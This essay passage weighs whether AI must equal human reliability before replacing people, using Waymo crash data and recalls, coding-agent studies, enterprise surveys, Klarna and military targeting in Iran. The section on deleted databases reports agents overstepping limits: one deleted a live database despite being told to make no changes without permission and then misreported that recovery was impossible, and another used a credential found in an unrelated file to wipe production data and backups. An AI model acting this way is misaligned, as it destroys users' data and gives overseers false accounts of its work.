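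The human rates come from police records, which miss many crashes. Waymo corrects the injury rate by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others. It uses the method of *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million driverless miles.

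The comparison has several limits. The human drivers include drunk, tired and distracted ones, so the comparison doesn't show that the cars are safer than a careful person. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Waymo also combines the results of every version of its software, and Reimer warns that today's cars may behave differently from those that drove many of the miles. Waymo replies that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. The comparison also leaves out freeways.

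The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Until 2025, federal rules made companies report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the reports of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of them. By this standard, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that injury crashes were 81% less common, close to Waymo's own figure. The overall crash rate ranged from 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven little.

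Such judgements are subjective, although Teoh and colleagues made sure at least two of the three agreed on each case. They also had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles driven. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate whether their cars are also safer than human drivers.

### Closed lanes and school buses

These statistics do not cover freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into construction zones in May 2026, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it recalled 3,871 driving systems because the software might drive a car into a closed freeway construction zone, according to a second notice from NHTSA (2026). It began gradually resuming freeway rides in late July.

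On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, as Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere else.

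Later that month Waymo filed two recalls covering its entire fleet. One concerned police hand signals and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had already updated its software to address that problem. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The federal recall notice mentions at least eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). Wilkins also says that three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days after a software update on 6 November. California dates its three-car incident to the day before the update, so it is unclear whether the update failed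 within days.

Waymo says the cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt in the construction zones. A count of crashes would have missed the problem, even though people were working there.

Waymo's cars had similar trouble with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop sign was still out. Waymo updated the software, but its cars kept passing stopped buses, and most of the violations now under federal investigation happened after the update. Investigators are also looking into a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries.

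Both faults resemble KataGo's weakness in Go, where training on known examples didn't prevent new variations, though the causes may be different. They also show a drawback of running identical copies of one system. If several Waymo cars drive through a line of cones, a regulator has reason to stop all Waymo cars, whereas the police can fine a person who does it without stopping other drivers.

Even so, driving is the best evidence for the view that AI must be as reliable as people to replace them. The IIHS figures end in 2024, and Waymo's cars drove about four-fifths of their miles after that, so they were already safer than people on city streets before most of the expansion. Elsewhere Waymo worked around the cars' faults by limiting where they went and having people available to help. Brooks was right that rare situations would delay the cars, whether or not he is right about AGI.

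The remaining errors endanger people who never chose to ride in the cars, such as road workers and schoolchildren. But Waymo also loses heavily when the cars fail, because it owns and runs them. Teoh and colleagues say that two other companies' driverless programmes each ended after one notorious crash. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

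The public may not accept self-driving cars that are only as reliable as human drivers. Reimer thinks the cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to spread much further. Waymo argues against waiting for perfection. It cites a RAND Corporation study whose model found that introducing cars only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is the usual argument for comparing a faulty system with the alternative, but it supports early use only if the machine already does better than people.

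### Coding agents and the code they produce

Programmers adopted AI without waiting for it to become nearly as reliable as a human. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, 84% were using AI tools or planned to. More distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%). They could use tools they distrusted because they already had ways to catch and undo their own mistakes, such as running tests and going back to the previous version.

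*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had told them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that were later reversed did not rise.

That is encouraging, but a constant failure rate still means more failures when there are more changes. A team that reverses 2% of its changes has 20 bad ones to deal with at 1,000 changes a year and 40 at 2,000. Developers told to double their number of changes can also do it partly by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

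The second study looked at whether the extra code reached anyone. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

Unreliable code could explain part of this gap, if checking and repairing it took up the time people saved. But if coding is only a third of a developer's job, as Narayanan estimates, the gap would be about as large even with perfect code. If that third went 2.8 times as fast and the rest took the same time, the whole job would take 79% of the original time, and output would rise by 27%. The close match with 30% may be partly luck, since 180% was the largest increase in coding rather than the average.

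Some of the errors may also not have appeared yet. A programmer who blogs as fffej compares hidden bugs to claims that insurers know exist but have not yet received, such as those for Christmas car crashes that drivers report in January. Users find bugs by running the code. If a company doubles its code and customers use the product no more than before, each part runs half as often on average, and a bug that would have appeared after six months takes a year. An early finding that AI code has no more bugs than human code could therefore be wrong.

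The stagnant downloads fit this worry, though downloads are a crude measure of use. They also suggest that few people are running the new code, so its hidden bugs are probably doing little harm so far. One reader of fffej's post proposed having AI imitate users to find the bugs early. That should work for crashes, but it would be less useful for a program that runs smoothly and does something its users never wanted.

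### Two deleted databases

Not every mistake by a coding agent was easy to reverse. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent made by Replit, and had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. He got the records back. Replit apologised and said it would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

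PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, had a worse experience in April 2026. According to its founder, Jer Crane, an agent was doing routine work on a test system when it had a problem with its login details. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in the programming tool Cursor, found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete what turned out to be the live database. The deletion took nine seconds. The hosting company, Railway, had stored the backups with the data, so the agent deleted those too. Customers arrived to collect cars for which the rental firms no longer had bookings. Railway later recovered the data.

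A more reliable model would make such deletions rarer. But each agent also had more access than its task required, and a careless employee with the same access could have done the same damage. Separate databases, credentials limited to what the job needs, and backups stored elsewhere would have prevented most of the harm, however the agent behaved.

In programming, people mostly worked around AI's unreliability instead of waiting for it to improve, as those who expected faulty but useful systems to be adopted had predicted. Programmers dealt with most of the errors themselves, but the errors affected their customers when an agent could act on a live system before anyone checked what it was doing.

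### Companies that keep a person at the last step

Other companies face a similar decision about whether an agent may change a live system without a person's approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports surveys on this by the technology publication VentureBeat. Among respondents whose companies used autonomous agents, the share that allowed some unreviewed changes, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The August figure includes 32% who already allowed them, for certain low-risk agents or changes, and 24% who were working towards it. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

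VentureBeat surveyed different people each month, all readers or panel members who chose to take part, and only 140 responded in August. More of the August group had the final say over buying AI. Plumb points out that the share also fell among such buyers, from 88% to 61%, but these too were separate, self-selected groups. Companies rarely rewrite their rules within a month, so some of the fall probably reflects who answered. The August figures are better evidence of roughly how divided companies were than of a sudden loss of trust.

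Of the respondents whose companies test AI before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. This could happen even with a low failure rate. A company that released 50 features a year, each with a 2% chance of such a failure, would have a 64% chance of at least one. Still, because of these failures, a company might use automated tests and also want a person to approve the release. Use of OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys, even as fewer respondents were willing to approve releases based on the tests alone.

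The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known case of a firm that changed its mind about relying on AI. In early 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again so that customers could always reach a person.

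Marcus and Karpathy both expected some companies to rehire, and Klarna fits their predictions. Its customers got poorer service until Klarna decided that this was bad for business. But Klarna kept its AI assistant, and said in late 2025 that the assistant was doing the work of 853 people, more than before. Klarna still used AI for most of its chats after admitting that the service had got worse, which suggests that AI doesn't always have to be as reliable as people to replace them. The evidence would be stronger if Klarna had published how often the assistant and its staff each made mistakes, and what those mistakes cost.

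Companies that would lose more from each mistake tend to limit what agents may decide. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes several. At Duke Energy, an American electricity company, agents run simulations for planning the grid, but engineers check the output and decide what to do. At DBS Bank, chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents help draft reports on whether to lend, but staff are responsible for the final analysis. Keeping staff responsible seems wise, since small chances of error can add up over so many agents.

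The taxi company Lyft lets its AI customer-service agents work out how to handle a problem but sends cases involving fraud or safety to people. Its staff told Lorica that scripting every step would leave an agent unable to handle anything unexpected. Limiting what the agent may do avoids this, since the limit applies however the agent handles the problem.

Lorica warns that most reports of successful projects come from the companies themselves or those selling the technology. Failures are harder to see. Wood Mackenzie, a research firm, found that 88% of its own trial AI projects never reached widespread use. Unreliability may have stopped some of them, but Lorica's examples suggest that disorganised data and old software systems are also common obstacles, as Narayanan would expect.

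### Targeting in the Iran war

These companies held AI back where mistakes would be expensive, and Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers before most of their expansion. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 suggests that armed forces may not be as careful when choosing what to bomb. Palantir's Maven, a system that uses AI to help find and select targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

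One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

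The strike therefore isn't a proven failure of machine learning. If the military's records still listed the school as a military building, a model that read them perfectly would have recommended the same target. That would be an error in the system's input, like the faulty specifications that voting can't correct.

People could have checked the targets even though there were so many. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but 50 teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes for each, and planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war. Such checks matter only if the people approving a strike had the time, the information and the willingness to reject it, and Amodei's statement that a human decides doesn't establish that they did.

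It is clearer that the armed forces used AI for deadly work without first showing the public that it was reliable. They relied on human approval to catch its mistakes, and whether that worked at Minab is still disputed. This suggests that people will adopt faulty systems wherever they are useful enough, rather than wait for reliability when lives are at stake. It would not suggest this if the military had private evidence that the system was more dependable than the analysts it assisted.

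Part of the difference from driving is who bears the consequences of errors. Waymo lost its freeway business in California over incidents that, by its account, hurt nobody. The families in Minab had no regulator who could suspend Maven, no contract with Palantir and no way to inspect the evidence. An army at war also gains from striking faster than its enemy, so it has a strong reason to accept errors that harm other people.

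The Pentagon's findings could still change what others learn from the strike. If outdated records were the only cause, the remedy would be to keep them current, and a more reliable model would not have helped. If officers had good information but approved the target because the system suggested it, they made the same mistake as the volunteers who followed a chatbot's wrong answers, and having a human make the final decision was not enough of a safeguard.
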